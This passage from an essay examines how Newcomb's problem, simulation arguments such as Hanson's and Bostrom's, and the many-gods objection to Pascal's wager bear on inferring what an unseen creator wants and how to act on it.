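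A reader who commented on the article asked why the being has no strategy of not existing. We would also see silence if there were no such being, and we can't use the game to tell the two cases apart, because the being's existence is one of its premises. In *Superior Beings* (1983), Brams describes his results as conceptual guides without any empirical support. That seems right, since they show what a being with certain goals would do if it reasoned in a certain way.

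### Created for what you will choose

The next argument relies on Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, credits the problem to William Newcomb and says the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers. One box holds 1,000 dollars, and a second, closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise.

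The case for taking one box is that, if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one get 990,000 dollars on average and people who take both get 11,000. The case for taking both is that the money is already there or it isn't, and either way the second box adds 1,000 dollars.

In a harder version, both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million before you choose. The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks you should obviously take both. He is criticising a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that recommends taking only one. Under their theory, you compare what would have happened if the theory had recommended each choice. If it had recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left out the million.

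The LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011) replaces the million dollars in Newcomb's problem with your own existence. Omega, a trustworthy being, shows you two boxes with 100 dollars in each and lets you take both or only box B. Omega then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus used only those human embryo blueprints that he predicted would grow into people who take only box B in this situation. His predictions were very good, though not perfect. If you would take one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, it seems you should also take only box B here and give up 100 dollars.

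The post then replaces Prometheus with evolution. You exist because your ancestors had children, so by the same reasoning you should try to have as many descendants as possible, even when this means acting immorally. The post doesn't recommend this. It ends with a request for readers to refute the argument, and the comments contain several attempts.

The most common reply is that you already exist, so if you take both boxes you won't vanish, and Prometheus will merely have made a mistake. The post responds that the same reasoning would have you take both transparent boxes, so the reply won't persuade anyone who takes one. But the stakes can change people's minds. The commenter Aris Katsaris imagines a Prometheus who creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris would take the money, because he already knows he wouldn't choose mutilation,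 even if nearly everyone else this Prometheus created would.

Schwarz uses a similar case against Yudkowsky and Soares's decision theory. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. Under the theory, he should therefore have children. Schwarz takes this as a reason to reject the theory, since people who follow it will have much worse lives than people who consider only what their choices cause.

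Another objection applies only to evolution. Prometheus examined a person's blueprint and predicted what that person would do, but natural selection makes no predictions and only leaves more descendants of those who reproduced. The post's defender replies that a predictor needn't understand you. Suppose Omega fills the box if the past player most like you took one box. Your choice is then good evidence of what is in the box, even though nobody has modelled you.

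One commenter answers by supposing that people make the same choice as their parents 95 per cent of the time. If you knew nothing about your parents, your own decision would be strong evidence of theirs. But you exist, so you know they had a child, and deciding not to have children can't make that less probable, since the parents of childless people had children too.

Others compare the argument to the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers then get cancer more often, yet giving up smoking wouldn't protect anyone. Likewise, genes that make people put morality before reproduction may have made their ancestors less likely to have children, but acting immorally now doesn't give you different genes. The defender replies that the lesion affects only an urge, whereas genes spread or disappear depending on what people finally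 decide, which makes the case closer to Newcomb's problem. This is true of the genes you pass on, but your decision doesn't affect whether your ancestors passed those genes on to you.

These replies mostly accept that we know what the creator was selecting for, which is true in the story because Omega tells us. *Every one boxer has a price*, another LessWrong post, points out that standard versions of Newcomb's problem stipulate what the predictor does but not its motives. Outside such stories, nobody tells us what a creator was selecting for, and we can't work out what its test was just from the fact that we exist and so must have passed.

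Suppose you know that Prometheus selected people by how many boxes they would take, but you don't know which choice he wanted. You think the two equally likely, and his predictions are 99 per cent accurate. Whether you take one box or both, you should then become 99 per cent sure that he wanted people who make that choice, so your existence gives you no reason to prefer either.

We do know that our ancestors reproduced, but even if we pretend that evolution has wishes, this doesn't determine what we should do to please it. One commenter asked whether to copy the behaviour that gave our ancestors many children or to do whatever would produce the most children today, and the post's author was unsure. Another suggested following our sexual desires and using contraception. Few of our ancestors could reliably have sex without risking children, so their success can't show whether a selector would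 have wanted the sex or the children. As with any choice, we can't learn from it about options that weren't available.

### Pleasing the people who run the simulation

A creator might also be a person running a computer simulation. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* that at least one of three claims is true: humans will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

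In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) asks what we should do if we might be living in a simulation run by our descendants. He suggests that if they like entertaining simulations, we should be entertaining so that they keep us running. If they enjoy playing famous people, we should keep the celebrities around us happy. If they like to reward and punish, we should live in ways they would praise. If they prefer simulations that resemble their own past, we should make our world look likely to become rich, because theirs did.

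Hanson's readers noticed that each recommendation starts from an assumed wish. Hal Finney, whom Hanson quotes in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), counted 21 "if"s in a draft and complained that so much depended on the simulators' motives. In a later exchange with Hanson, Mark Walker suggested that the simulators might want to study people who don't know about the simulation, in which case we should behave as if we weren't in one. In the same discussion, Bostrom thought that simulators would often stop a simulation once its inhabitants became posthuman, because running it would then take a lot of computing power. If so, simulators might have a reason to switch us off if we looked likely to become rich.

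Hanson's answer is to average over the possibilities. We can draw conclusions for our behaviour to the extent that the different simulations we might be in push us the same way on average. Suppose living dramatically would raise your chance of survival by 10 percentage points if the simulators want entertainment, but lower it by 30 points if they want a realistic history. If p is the probability that they want entertainment, drama improves your chances only if

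10·p > 30·(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 3/4. This is the same kind of threshold as the doctor's, who treats a patient only if the risk is high enough.

Hanson thinks that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will be for entertainment, judging by the simulations people make now, though he accepts that future ones will differ in ways we can't foresee. This is better evidence than we have about the tastes of a god, because Hanson's simulators are our own descendants. But it may not be good enough to tell 80 per cent from 70, and those two figures would justify opposite choices. Brooks (2002), in *Life's a sim and then you're deleted*, quotes Bostrom as saying that we have no direct access to how the simulators set things up, and that the least misleading advice is to carry on as before.

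Some of Hanson's advice requires less knowledge of the simulators' motives. If most simulations stop before the end of human history, then a simulated person has less future to save for than she thinks, which gives her a reason to live more for today. This is true whether the simulators get bored, run short of money or finish their research. She still has to weigh that reason against the possibility that she isn't in a simulation and will need her savings.

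*Does the simulation have an evil or indifferent designer?* (Marginal Revolution, 2008) tries to infer the designer's motive instead of assuming one. It supposes that many designers compete to make simulations. Good designers accept ethical limits, which slow them down, just as a farmer who promises to grow apples in a "green" way can't grow them as cheaply. Evil designers spend effort on being evil. Designers who don't care about us neither limit their work nor spend this effort, so they would make the most simulations, and we would probably be in one of theirs.

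Suppose there are equal numbers of good, evil and indifferent designers, and that for every simulation a good designer makes, an evil one makes two and an indifferent one makes 20. If the simulations contain similar numbers of people, the probability that our designer is indifferent is 20/23, or 87 per cent. But if there were 20 good designers for every indifferent one, our designer would be as likely to be good as indifferent. The post gives a reason to think that indifferent designers make more simulations, but not that they are as common as the other kinds.

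The post also supports this conclusion by noting that indifferent machines make most of the things around us. A machine that makes toys doesn't care about children, though the person who bought the machine may. The post allows for this by distinguishing the immediate maker of our world from a master creator behind it, and expresses more confidence that the immediate maker is indifferent. A designer indifferent to our suffering might still care a great deal about whether we are entertaining, so this inference wouldn't refute Hanson's advice.

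### Gods who want opposite things

Philosophers have argued for much longer about a similar problem with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician of the seventeenth century, thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that we should believe anyway. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, believing brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value. However small the probability of God's existence, as long as it is above zero, the expected utility of believing is infinite:

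p·∞ + (1 − p)·(a finite amount) = ∞

In his wager, Pascal assumes that God rewards belief. The many-gods objection is that other gods might reward something else. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, traces an early version to Denis Diderot, who remarked that an imam could reason the same way just as well. Later critics added a god who saves only people who don't believe in any god. Another example, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. If any of these gods has a probability above zero, refusing to believe has an infinite expected utility too.

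Duncan thinks this version of the objection is too easy. If salvation has infinite utility, a lottery ticket that wins it with a probability of 999,999 in a million has the same expected utility as one that wins it with a probability of one in a million, but only a fool would be indifferent between them. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, raise the related difficulty that tossing a coin to decide whether to believe would also have infinite expected utility.

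Duncan therefore gives salvation a very large but finite utility, H. Let p₁ be the probability of a god who saves only Christians and p₂ the probability of one who saves only non-believers. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than unbelief if

H·(p₁ − p₂) > f

where f is the worldly advantage of not believing, together with what each side would get from the gods who don't save it. Since H can be as large as we like, f hardly matters, and the better bet depends on which god is more probable. If p₁ is 0.00002 and p₂ is 0.00001, we should believe.

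This makes the tie very easy to break if we have any reason to think one god more probable than its opposite. Duncan considers a reason on each side. The New Testament is testimony for a god who favours Christians, though he thinks it is extremely weak evidence, and no scripture describes a god who favours sceptics. On the other side, he argues that a good god wouldn't save people according to their beliefs at all, but that a god who did so after giving us little evidence would be less unjust if he rewarded those who respected the lack of it. Duncan finds both gods so improbable that he doesn't think anyone can judge which reason is stronger. Someone who trusts the Gospels more could reasonably disagree, because she would have evidence for one god over the other.

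Simplicity is a less promising way to choose. George Schlesinger and William Lycan appealed to it, and *Betting on God* (1999) argues that their attempt fails. We saw that reversing all of an agent's rewards makes their description only slightly longer, so the descriptions of a god who rewards belief and one who punishes it should also differ only slightly in length. With a prize as large as H, even a one-bit difference would settle the wager, but which description is longer may depend on the language we use.

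The larger the prize H, the smaller the difference in probability that can determine which choice is better, and the more we lose if we get the direction of that difference wrong. Suppose we know only that each god's probability is between zero and one in a thousand. Believing could then be better or worse than not believing by nearly H/1,000, and making H larger gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

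Records of other creators could provide such a reason. Suppose we learned that 1,000 simulations like ours had existed, and that the simulators had rewarded kindness in 900 of them and cruelty in 100. If we had no reason to think ours unusual, and the rewards were equally large, we should be kind even if we cared only about the reward. But people inside a single simulation have no way to observe what other simulators have done.
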